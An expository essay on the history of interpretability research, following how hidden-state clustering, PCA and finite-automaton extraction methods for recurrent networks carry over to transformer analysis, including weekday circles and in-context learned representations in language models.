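# From recurrent-network hidden states to transformer circuits: what interpretability inherited and what changed

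## Recurrent networks, transformers and their internal states

A neural network that handles language turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and puts that vector through many rounds of arithmetic to produce an output. Training sets the coefficients of this arithmetic, called weights, by adjusting them little by little to reduce the network's errors. Anyone with access to a trained network can record every intermediate number, but these numbers are unlabeled, and much of interpretability research consists of working out what they represent. Since the late 1980s, researchers have attempted this with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a vector from each step to the next. Most current work concerns transformers, which process all positions of a text in parallel and are the design behind today's large language models.

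Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to trying to recover readable source code from a complicated compiled program. Olah extended the comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). The weights correspond to the compiled program, and the activations, the intermediate numbers produced by a particular input, correspond to the program's memory. A reverse engineer has to work out how that memory divides into variables and what each variable means. Researchers who studied the insides of recurrent networks decades earlier faced much the same problem, with a far smaller memory to search.

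*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, counts studies of recurrent networks from the early 1990s onward as part of the field's history, though it notes that they predate the field's name. It also says that recent work on large language models "resonates" with early attempts to extract explicit machines from recurrent networks. Such a resemblance is evidence only of a parallel, because two groups studying unlabelled vectors may well choose the same statistics independently. Evidence of a link between the later work and the earlier would be a citation, a shared author or an acknowledged borrowing.

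### The recurrent update

The simplest recurrent network applies one formula at every step:

h_t = tanh(W h_(t−1) + U x_t + b)

Here x_t is the vector for the item at step t, h_(t−1) is the hidden state from the previous step, and h_t is the new hidden state. The matrices W and U hold weights, b holds constant offsets, and the function tanh squeezes each resulting number into the range from −1 to 1. Another matrix turns h_t into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. In their textbook chapter *RNNs and LSTMs*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out that the matrices stay the same throughout the sequence and only the hidden state changes.

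A network with two units (a unit is one coordinate of the hidden state) is small enough to run by hand. Let the input be a single number, 0 or 1, set the offsets to zero, and choose the weights so that

unit 1 = tanh(input + 0.5 × previous value of unit 2)

unit 2 = tanh(previous value of unit 1)

Both units start at 0, and the sequence is 1, 0, 1. At the first step unit 1 becomes tanh(1) = 0.76 and unit 2 stays at 0. At the second step the input is 0, so unit 1 falls to 0, while unit 2 picks up the old value of unit 1 and becomes tanh(0.76) = 0.64. At the third step unit 1 becomes tanh(1 + 0.32) = 0.87 and unit 2 returns to 0. The same arithmetic gives the hidden state for every three-item sequence that ends in 1:

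| Sequence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

Two numbers are enough to tell the four histories apart. Unit 2 is easy to read because it is high exactly when the second item was 1. Unit 1 is harder to read because its value depends mostly on the current item, and the only trace of the first item is the small gap between 0.76 and 0.87. Someone who watched unit 1 on a few sequences would probably label it "current input" and miss its dependence on the first item. That trace also fades. After two more zeros, the states for the sequences that began 0, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 1 differ by less than 0.03.

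The design goes back to Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). After each step, his simple recurrent network copied the values of its hidden units, one for one, into a set of "context units", which fed back into the hidden units along with the next input. (His units ranged from 0 to 1 and the context units started at 0.5; the tanh formula is a later form of the same idea.) Earlier models had mostly represented time as position in a long input vector, with the first event in the first slot, the second in the next, and so on. Elman objected that this puts a rigid limit on the length of a sequence, and that the same pattern produces a quite different vector if it begins a slot later. He preferred to represent time only through its effect on processing.

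### The LSTM's memory cell

Fading traces are a serious problem in language. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The flights the airline was canceling were full". To predict "were", a network has to retain the plural "flights" while it reads the nearer, singular "airline". Simple recurrent networks do this badly for two reasons. Their hidden units have to support the current prediction while preserving information for later ones. And in training, the error signal is multiplied at each step as it travels backwards, which often shrinks it towards zero before it reaches the relevant word.

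Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the LSTM, or long short-term memory network, in 1997 to deal with this. It adds a second vector, the memory cells c, with an update of its own:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t

The sign ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The vector g_t holds candidate new content, which the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden state, much as a simple recurrent network does. The vectors f_t and i_t are gates with entries between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the same two sources with separate weights. A cell keeps its old value when the forget gate f_t is near 1 and the input gate i_t is near 0, and loses it when f_t is near 0. A third gate, the output gate, controls how much of each cell's value enters the hidden state h_t.

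Small differences in a forget gate's value have large effects over many steps. If nothing new is added to a cell, it keeps 37 per cent of its value after a hundred steps with the gate at 0.99, but less than 0.01 per cent with the gate at 0.9. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, also stress that the cell's update formula uses addition. Addition passes the error signal back without shrinking it, so the signal can travel many steps until a forget gate cuts it off.

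An LSTM therefore carries two vectors forward, h and c, which together form its record of the past. A researcher studying an LSTM has to decide which of them to analyze.

### The transformer

Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, was first developed to fix a limitation of recurrent networks. In early neural translation systems, one recurrent network processed the source sentence, and a second, which received only the first network's final hidden state, produced the translation. Jurafsky and Martin call that state a bottleneck because it had to represent everything about the source sentence. Attention gave the second network a weighted average of all the first network's hidden states, with new weights for every word of the translation. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which uses attention without recurrence.

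A transformer language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, with information about its position mixed in. From there on every position has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back:

new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the feedforward network

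Only the attention heads move information between positions. The feedforward network processes each position of the stream separately, after the heads have added their output. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at each position into a probability for every possible next token.

*Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how one attention head works. The head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position three, it takes the dot product of the query at position three with the keys at positions one, two and three, and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the key. It then converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 1, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The head uses these weights to sum the three values, and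 a fourth matrix converts the sum to the size of the stream. The head can't use later positions, because they contain the words that the model is learning to predict. The original transformer had eight such heads in each layer and a stream of 512 numbers per position.

Elhage and colleagues drew out two consequences that much later research relies on. First, where a head takes information from is separable from what it takes. The queries and keys determine where, and the values and output matrix determine what. Second, because every component only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have written. What one layer writes stays there unless another layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by writing the negative of what they read.

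In a note in the same paper, Elhage and colleagues trace the residual stream back to highway networks and LSTMs, both from Schmidhuber's group. The formulas are similar: an LSTM cell adds new content to its old value from one word to the next, and a residual stream does so from one layer to the next. This link concerns the design of networks and doesn't show where the methods for studying them came from.

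The training task has hardly changed. Elman trained his networks to predict the next item in a sequence, and transformer language models learn to predict the next token. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Elman measured squared error, whereas language models now use the negative natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual next token. This loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Similar findings inside the two kinds of network may therefore be partly due to the shared task, whatever their architectures have in common.

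### State over time and state over depth

Another of Jurafsky and Martin's sentences is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", because "keys" is plural.

In a recurrent network with one layer, the state after word five is a single vector, h_5. The network has overwritten the state it had after "keys", so it can still use the fact that "keys" is plural only if h_5 encodes it. That information must have remained through three further applications of the same weights. The vector has the same length after five words as after five thousand, so the network must compress a longer text more.

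In a transformer with twelve layers, the phrase is ambiguous. Position five alone has thirteen vectors: the one that enters the first layer and the one that leaves each of the twelve. Each layer uses its own weights to produce the next vector. The vectors at "keys" also remain available, and later words do not alter them. Suppose a head in the eighth layer copies the information that "keys" is plural from position two to position five. A researcher who examined position five at the third layer might find no trace of that information, because the model would still have it but would not yet have copied it there.

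Recurrent networks can have depth too. Karpathy and colleagues trained networks of one, two and three layers, in which each layer passes its hidden states up to the next, with weights that differ between layers but stay constant through time. These networks still carry only one fixed-size state per layer from one word to the next, while a transformer, which may have 96 layers or more, keeps a record that grows with the text. In that respect the transformer returned to something like the arrangement Elman had rejected. It lays the sequence out in space, has a maximum length (the context window, thousands of tokens long), and needs an explicit signal for position.

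This difference affects which questions make sense for each kind of network. If two texts bring a recurrent network to exactly the same state, it must respond identically to whatever words follow. One can also apply the same update to the state repeatedly to see where it goes. Neither is true of the vector at a transformer's latest position. Two texts could produce identical vectors there, and identical predictions for the next word, but still lead to different predictions a word later, because the heads at the new position also draw on the vectors at all earlier positions. In the twelve-layer model, the nearest counterpart to h_5 is the full set of sixty-five vectors across all five positions, and each new word adds thirteen more.

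## Clustering and projecting hidden states

A trained recurrent network produces a new hidden state for every word it processes, so even a small corpus produces tens of thousands of unlabeled vectors. In the late 1980s, researchers began to analyze these vectors with two standard statistical tools. Hierarchical clustering arranges the vectors in a tree by similarity. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes of the space so that the first few capture as much of the variation as possible.

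Researchers used both tools on networks without recurrence before applying them to recurrent ones. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) cites Geoffrey Hinton's work on kinship and Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg's NETtalk among earlier analyses of hidden units. Hinton's family-tree network (1986) learned to complete statements about who was related to whom, and its hidden units learned to encode facts such as a person's generation. NETtalk (1987) learned to turn spelling into pronunciation. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged its hidden vectors for each letter-sound pair and clustered the averages, vowels and consonants fell into separate branches.

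### How the two procedures work

The researcher stops training, runs a set of sentences through the network, and saves the hidden state after each word. Hierarchical clustering starts with each saved vector as its own cluster, joins the two closest clusters, and repeats until only one remains. In the resulting tree, the height of each join shows the distance between the clusters it connects. The researcher has to choose how to measure the distance between two vectors and how to extend that measure to clusters of several vectors, for example by averaging over all pairs.

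For example, in the two-unit network worked through earlier, the states after the sequences 0, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 1 are (0.76, 0) and (0.87, 0), which are 0.11 apart. The states after 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1 are also 0.11 apart, and the two pairs are about 0.64 apart. Clustering therefore joins the states within each pair first, then joins the two pairs at the top of the tree. From the top down, the tree splits the sequences by their second item and then by their first.

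For PCA, the researcher subtracts the mean state m from each saved state h and computes the covariance matrix

C = average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ

and then finds its eigenvectors, the directions v for which C v = λ v. The number λ is the variance of the states along v. The direction with the largest λ is the first principal component, the next largest gives the second, and so on, all at right angles. A state's coordinate on a component is the dot product of v with h − m.

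In the two-unit network, the first principal component is unit 2, which accounts for about 97 per cent of the variance, and the second is unit 1. A plot of the first component alone would show no trace of the first item in the sequence, although the network still retains one. PCA ranks directions by variance, and a direction with little variance can still matter to the computation.

### Word categories in a simple recurrent network

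In 1990 Elman used clustering to test whether a network trained only on word order would form grammatical categories. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, using templates such as "human noun, verb of eating, food noun". Each word was a string of 31 bits with a different bit switched on, so no word's input resembled any other's. The sentences were joined into one continuous stream, whose length the paper gives as both 27,534 and 27,354 words. Elman trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict each next word, using six passes through the stream.

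Nobody could predict this stream exactly, since many words can follow "woman". Elman therefore compared the network's outputs with how often each word followed the same sentence beginning in the corpus. The mean cosine between the output and frequency vectors was 0.916, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

He then froze the weights, ran the corpus through once more, and averaged the hidden states that followed each word. He clustered the resulting 29 vectors of 150 numbers. The tree divided first into verbs and nouns. The verbs separated by whether they required, allowed or excluded a direct object. The nouns separated into animate and inanimate, the animates into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Among the inanimates, breakable things and food had their own branches. The input didn't mark any of these categories, so the network could only have learned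 them from the order of the words.

Or so it appears. In a footnote Elman passed on a warning from Tony Plate that the averaging might produce such a tree by itself. Leaving out the squashing function and the offsets,

mean state after a word ≈ U x_word + W × (mean state before that word)

The same verbs come before the food words "cookie" and "bread", so the second term is nearly the same for both, whatever the weights in W. Their average hidden states therefore resemble each other even in an untrained network. Plate's remedy was to cluster the individual states and check that each occurrence of a word lay closer to other occurrences of that word than to anything else.

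Elman did this for the whole corpus. No occurrence of any word landed in another word's branch, and the numerical results implied the same upper tree as before, so averaging had not hidden a disorderly scatter. The result is weaker evidence that training produced the categories, because an untrained network also has separate input weights for each word and would tend to keep each word's occurrences together. Clustering an untrained network's states on the same sentences would test this more directly. Researchers later adopted such random-network baselines for probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from activations.

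Another of Elman's experiments has the same ambiguity. He replaced "man" everywhere with a new word, "zog", whose input bit had never been switched on during training, and ran 10,000 new sentences through the network without further training. In the new tree, "zog" appeared where "man" had been. Elman compared this to a person guessing at an unfamiliar word from its context. But the weights from the "zog" bit were untrained, so the word's place in the tree came from the preceding states, which is the effect Plate described. The result does show that those states carry information about what kind of word should come next.

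The tree of individual states also showed differences between occurrences of the same word, which averaging each word's states had hidden. Most occurrences of "boy" at the start of a sentence grouped together, as did most of those at the end. The same was true of "girl".

### Trajectories through a sentence

In his 1991 paper, Elman moved beyond clustering because a tree shows the space only indirectly and plays down the order in which the states occur. Some states matter because of where the network can go from them. He wanted to follow the network word by word through a sentence, but with 70 hidden units he could not plot the states directly. He also had no reason to expect any interesting property to line up with a single unit, so he used PCA to find new axes that combined many units.

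The new task had a lexicon of 23 items and included relative clauses. A verb had to agree with its subject even when a clause with its own subject and verb came between them, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". When Elman trained a network on the full mixture from the start, it failed to learn the task. He then trained in four phases, each with 10,000 sentences shown five times. The first phase had only simple sentences, and the share with relative clauses rose to 25, 50 and 75 per cent in the later phases. On new sentences, the network's predictions had a mean cosine of 0.852 with the actual next-word frequencies.

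To find how the network tracked grammatical number, Elman compared two sentences it had not seen before, "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", which have the same relative clause. On the second principal component, their hidden-state paths separated at the first noun, stayed apart through the relative clause, and met again at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer affects which words can follow. The paths for the simple sentences "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys" also separated at the first noun and met again at the verb.

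Plotting the hidden states on the first and eleventh components showed how the network handled embedding. The sentence "boy chases boy" traced a path in this plane. A relative clause traced a path of the same shape, shifted left and slightly down, and lay closer to the noun it modified. A second embedded clause was shifted further, so the shift encoded depth. This encoding degraded after about three levels, which caused the most trouble in sentences where the network had to return to an unfinished outer clause and get its verb right.

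In one example, "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the network represented the two relative clauses differently, even though treating them identically would not have worsened its predictions. Elman noted that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had seen similar unnecessary distinctions in networks trained on sequences from finite automata.

Elman chose which components to plot after looking at the results, and seventy components make 2,415 possible pairs. He is unlikely to have looked first at the eleventh component, and a search through enough planes may turn up a suggestive shape by chance. The best support for the embedding result is therefore his report that every sentence of the same grammatical form gave the same pattern. He did not test whether pushing a state along the second component changed the predicted verb from singular to plural. His evidence that the network uses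 this direction is that the states separate along it over the same stretch in which the task requires the information.

Elman pointed out that PCA is linear. If the layer that receives the hidden state combines its components nonlinearly, no set of straight axes fully describes the computation. He still thought the plots answered a common complaint that distributed representations can't be analyzed. In these representations, each concept is a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. Elman replied that people who call a network's rules implicit are often describing only their own failure to understand the mechanism, and that the remedy was better analysis techniques.

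### Circles in language models

To get a vector from a transformer, a researcher must also choose a layer and a token position. Researchers then often follow a procedure close to Elman's, collecting activations for a set of words, averaging them if necessary, and plotting the leading principal components.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used clustering and projection to argue against the view that language models represent every feature as a single direction. They called a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A circle is an example, because its two coordinates depend on each other and both are needed to identify a point.

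To search for such features, they started from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They clustered the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and applied PCA to each result. Their simpler clustering method linked every pair of vectors above a similarity threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster, which is equivalent to cutting a single-linkage hierarchical tree at a fixed height. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. The days and months also formed such circles in the larger Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first component tracked how strongly the feature was active.

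To check their visual judgment, Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 clusters from GPT-2 with numerical measures of irreducibility. The three circles they had picked out by hand ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 weekday problems right and Meta's Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got only 8, about what guessing among seven days would give, although it had the circle too, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the task. In the two larger models, they moved the activation at the day's name to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the layer's whole activation at that word. This is evidence that the larger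 models use the circle, which a plot alone could not provide.

### Why the shapes arise

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain mathematically when activations should form such curves, or manifolds. They treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as dates around a year. If a model maps these values to directions continuously, with a different direction for each value, the directions must form a shape with the same topology as the feature, so an interval becomes a curve and a cycle becomes a loop.

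Length along the curve is proportional to distance in the feature if we also assume that, for nearby feature values, the cosine similarity of their directions is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, which is approximately −2g′(0)d² for small d. Adding up many small steps gives the constant of proportionality, √(−2g′(0)). The straight-line distance across a bend is not necessarily proportional to distance in the feature.

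Modell and colleagues also explain why a model might bend a curve through more dimensions than it seems to need. The next layer first takes weighted sums of its input. If the activation contains only a value z, a weighted sum can return z but not z². If the curve also has coordinates for z² and z³, later layers can use weighted sums to compute many more functions of z. Engels and colleagues had plotted the weekdays and months in Mistral 7B as flat circles, but in three dimensions these circles also rise and fall along the third component.

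In GPT-2, the order of the twentieth-century years along the curve matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the spacing between them did not match calendar time. Distances fitted much better on the scale log(2019 − year), which makes the decade from 1989 to 1999 more than four times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. Modell and colleagues tried this scale after the ordinary calendar scale fitted poorly, and they acknowledge that their method depends on a researcher first proposing a sensible distance.

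Another explanation starts from the statistics of the text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. In a 12-by-12 table of these frequencies, every row is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves, and the slowest pair gives month n the coordinates cos(2πn/12) and sin(2πn/12), which place the months on a circle in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues proved that this symmetry governs the geometry of word embedding models, which learn vectors from co-occurrence, and their predictions also matched the representations in large language models. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence in which two months occurred together. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant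 Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the proof to other symmetries and used it to explain a spherical arrangement of celestial objects in language models.

These results help explain why GPT-2 has a circle it doesn't use. A model trained to predict text can acquire the circle from the statistics of month and weekday names, before it has any use for calendar arithmetic. Elman's noun and verb branches similarly reflected which words occur near each other. Finding a shape in the hidden states is therefore good evidence about the data but much weaker evidence about the algorithm.

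### Structure that appears within a prompt

A model's activations can reflect a structure that a researcher invents for a single prompt, which pretraining cannot directly explain. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by a random walk between neighbors. At each stage they took the last 50 words, averaged the activations for each distinct word at one layer, and applied PCA to the averages. As the list grew, the plot of the first two components came to resemble the grid. When they arranged words on a ring instead, the plot formed a ring. In the ring experiment, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by layer 26, matching their positions on the invented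 ring.

When the words were the days of the week in a scrambled order, the first two components still showed a ring of the days in their usual order, and a ring in the scrambled order appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to follow the scrambled order. Anyone who had plotted only the first two components would have concluded that the prompt had not affected the hidden states.

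Park and colleagues acknowledge that PCA plots can mislead, and they added a measure that does not depend on choosing components:

E = sum of ‖h_i − h_j‖² over all neighboring words i and j

This quantity, the Dirichlet energy, is small when neighbors have similar activations. It fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise steeply. They took this as a sign that the model first infers the structure and then uses it to predict.

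*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* explains *ICLR*'s results more simply, attributing the model's success to attention heads that predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbors on the grid, so these heads can predict valid steps without a map of it. Ablating them substantially reduced performance. The map could arise because some heads copy information from the previous word into the current one, which mixes neighbors' vectors together. Applying one round of this mixing to random vectors was enough to recreate the plots.

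Suppose ten words are arranged in a ring, each with an unrelated random vector, and we add to each vector the average of its two neighbors' vectors. A pattern that completes k cycles around the ring is multiplied by 1 + cos(36° × k). The slowest pattern, with k = 1, grows by a factor of 1.81, while the fastest, in which neighbors have opposite values, disappears. PCA puts the strongest pattern first, and that pattern is a ring. This closely parallels Plate's warning from 1990, since in both cases traces of the preceding words, averaged over many contexts, produce the picture.

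Park and colleagues argued against copying as an explanation because a model that merely repeated neighbors it had seen once or twice would improve along a different curve from the one they measured. But a real copying mechanism may need more than two examples to work reliably, so the mismatch doesn't rule out copying. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two competing graphs and found both structures in the activations at once, in separate subspaces. Replacing late-layer activations with those from another prompt almost completely transferred the preference for one graph over the other. They concluded that models probably infer structure and copy transitions in parallel. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that even when models form the structure, they often cannot apply it flexibly to other tasks.

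### What lies between the points

A projection can show that activations vary systematically with some property of the input, provided that checks rule out averaging and chance as explanations for the pattern. A plot with no visible pattern is weak evidence that the property is absent, because it may lie in a later component that the plot doesn't show. A reader who infers a curve from a handful of points is making an assumption about activations that nobody has recorded.

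The weekday circle has become the test case for this assumption. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved Mistral 7B's activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) retested the idea, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. It found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days lie at least 44 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues then moved the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to a neighboring day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

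They also moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps. The model's later activations and output hardly changed near each day's position and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states.

In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered, with some in the gaps between days. To separate the day from its context, Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. This reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius and left seven distinct clusters. Because every weekday appears in the same contexts, this design removes Plate's problem, in which averaging mixes a word with the contexts it tends to occur in.

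Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers do not yet fully understand why activations sit in regions where small changes have little effect, so the steps suggest separate states but do not prove them. There are also only seven weekdays. A quantity with many graded values, such as color or the number of characters in a line, may have activations all along its curve, without the gaps seen for weekdays.

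## Extracting finite automata from hidden states

A finite automaton gives a rule for moving from one state to the next, which clustering and projection of hidden states do not. It has a fixed number of states, some marked as accepting, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input symbol. The automaton for odd parity, which accepts bit strings with an odd number of 1s, has two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. If a trained recurrent network worked this way, a researcher could replace its weights with a small table that a person could check. From the late 1980s, several groups tried to recover such tables from hidden states.

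### Networks trained on a finite-state grammar

In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988), Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland used training data from a known automaton. It was a small grammar from Arthur Reber's experiments on human learning, drawn as nodes joined by lettered arrows. Following the arrows from start to end spells out strings such as TXS and PTVV. Each of the five letters appears on two arrows and has different successors in each place, so the current letter alone is not enough to predict the next one.

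They trained one of Elman's simple recurrent networks, with three hidden units, on 60,000 of these strings. They then tested it on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3 per cent were grammatical. The network accepted every grammatical string and rejected all the others. Its hidden states clustered by the node the string had reached, regardless of the latest letter. Within each cluster, however, the states formed subgroups according to the path taken to the node, which an automaton does not record.

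A follow-up paper, *Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991), showed that this match depended on the size of the network. It repeated the training with 15 hidden units. The larger network could also reach perfect performance, but only two of the grammar's nodes had a single cluster each. The others had several, one for each way of arriving at the node. A network can therefore behave exactly like an automaton without having one cluster per state. Some three-unit networks instead gave nearly identical hidden states to two nodes that allow the same next letters but differ in what can come later, and then made mistakes further on.

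The traces of the path were useful when the task required them. With strings limited to eight letters, TSSXXV can continue with P or V, but TSSSXXV, one letter longer, can continue only with V. A 15-unit network learned this difference, and its output for P was 0.54 after the first string and 0.02 after the second. The traces existed before training. In an untrained network, the hidden states already clustered by letter and, within each letter, by path, much as Plate's warning about Elman's trees would suggest.

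In the hardest test Servan-Schreiber and colleagues ran, the last letter of each string had to repeat the first, with a stretch of ordinary grammar in between. An automaton needs two copies of that stretch, one for each first letter. After 900,000 training strings, the network chose the right last letter 75 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained it on strings in which the letter frequencies in the middle stretch differed slightly depending on the first letter, and it scored 100 per cent, even on test strings without that difference. Its hidden states for corresponding positions in the two copies were close together but not identical. They called such a network a "graded state machine", because a small shift in the state recorded the first letter while the rest of the state tracked the position in the stretch.

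### From cells to a transition table

Clusters still leave the transition table to be worked out. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992), automated this step. They used second-order networks, in which each weight multiplies the product of a hidden unit and an input unit, so that every input symbol in effect has its own weight matrix. They trained the networks to accept or reject whole strings. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, set out the procedure in full:

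1. Divide the range of each hidden unit, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. For N units this gives q^N cells.
2. Make the cell that contains the initial hidden state the automaton's start state. Mark a cell as accepting if the output unit is above 0.5 there.
3. Feed in each possible symbol and note which cell the new hidden state falls into. Every cell reached for the first time becomes a new state. Record the transition.
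4. Do the same from each new cell, starting from the hidden state that first reached it, until no new cells turn up.
5. Merge all states that no further input could tell apart, using a standard minimization algorithm.

Parity needs only one hidden unit, which can also serve as the output. Suppose the unit starts at 0 and training has produced these updates:

after a 0: new value = g(8 × (old value − 0.5))

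after a 1: new value = g(−8 × (old value − 0.5))

Here g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With q = 2, the cells are "low" and "high". From the initial value of 0, an input of 0 gives 0.018, which is low, and an input of 1 gives 0.982, which is high. From 0.982, an input of 0 gives 0.979, which is high, and an input of 1 gives 0.021, which is low. No new cells appear, so the procedure stops with the two-state parity automaton.

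A finer grid gives a larger table. With q = 50, each interval is 0.02 wide and the procedure visits four cells:

| Cell | First value in it | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 0 | 0.018, cell A | 0.982, cell B |
| B (accepting) | 0.982 | 0.979, cell C | 0.021, cell D |
| C (accepting) | 0.979 | 0.979, cell C | 0.021, cell D |
| D | 0.021 | 0.021, cell D | 0.979, cell C |

Minimization merges B with C, because both accept and their transitions are identical. It also merges A with D, because both reject, stay among the rejecting cells after a 0 and move to an accepting cell after a 1. The result is the same two-state automaton.

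In trained networks, different values of q often give automata that still differ after minimization. Giles and colleagues had a program generate a random ten-state automaton and, without looking at it, trained networks on 1,000 strings it had labeled. The coarsest grids gave a ten-state automaton, while finer grids usually gave automata with more than 100 states. They correctly guessed that the ten-state automaton was the right one. It classified all 65,535 test strings correctly, although the networks themselves misclassified up to about 1 per cent of them.

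Omlin and Giles tested this way of choosing more systematically. They trained 25 networks on each of five training sets, extracted automata with q from 2 to 10, and kept those that classified the whole training set correctly. The table gives average error rates on random strings of length 1,000:

| Training strings | Network | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
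| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |

In 2018 Ororbia, Xing and colleagues, a group that again included Giles, also reported extracted rules that outperformed the networks they came from.

The parity unit shows how an extracted automaton can be more accurate than its network. If the 8 in the unit's updates is replaced with 3, its state after twenty 1s is within about 0.001 of 0.5, so a little noise could change its answer. Extraction with two cells still yields a perfect parity automaton, because step 4 restarts from the first hidden state in each cell and so discards the drift that builds up over a long string. Omlin and Giles measured errors against the grammar that had labeled the strings, so their results are good evidence that extraction can recover a small grammar. But an automaton that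 makes far fewer errors than its network leaves out something the network does, so it can't be a full account of that network.

### Kolen's objection and Pollack's fractals

John Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that extracting finite automata from hidden states could produce illusions. He started from the automata-theory definition of a state, under which two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input. Dividing the hidden-state space into cells ignores this definition, because two hidden states in the same cell may later behave differently.

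He gave an example of a network with three hidden units, whose weights he had chosen himself. He started it from 1,000 points within 0.01 of each other. By the seventeenth step some of them were giving different outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network could reach. Using smaller cells only delays this split. An observer who records only which cell the network is in would see one state followed unpredictably by several others, although the network is deterministic.

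Kolen's other example was a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer who notes at regular intervals whether the dot is on the left or the right records runs of r's followed by runs of l's, with lengths that differ by at most one. Pooled over wheels of all speeds, these sequences form a context-free language that no finite automaton can recognize, because recognizing it means comparing two counts of any size. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the same wheels produce a context-sensitive language, which belongs to a harder class. This example is weaker than it looks, because the complexity comes from the pooling. A single wheel observed with two regions produces at most three kinds of sequence, by Kolen's own count.

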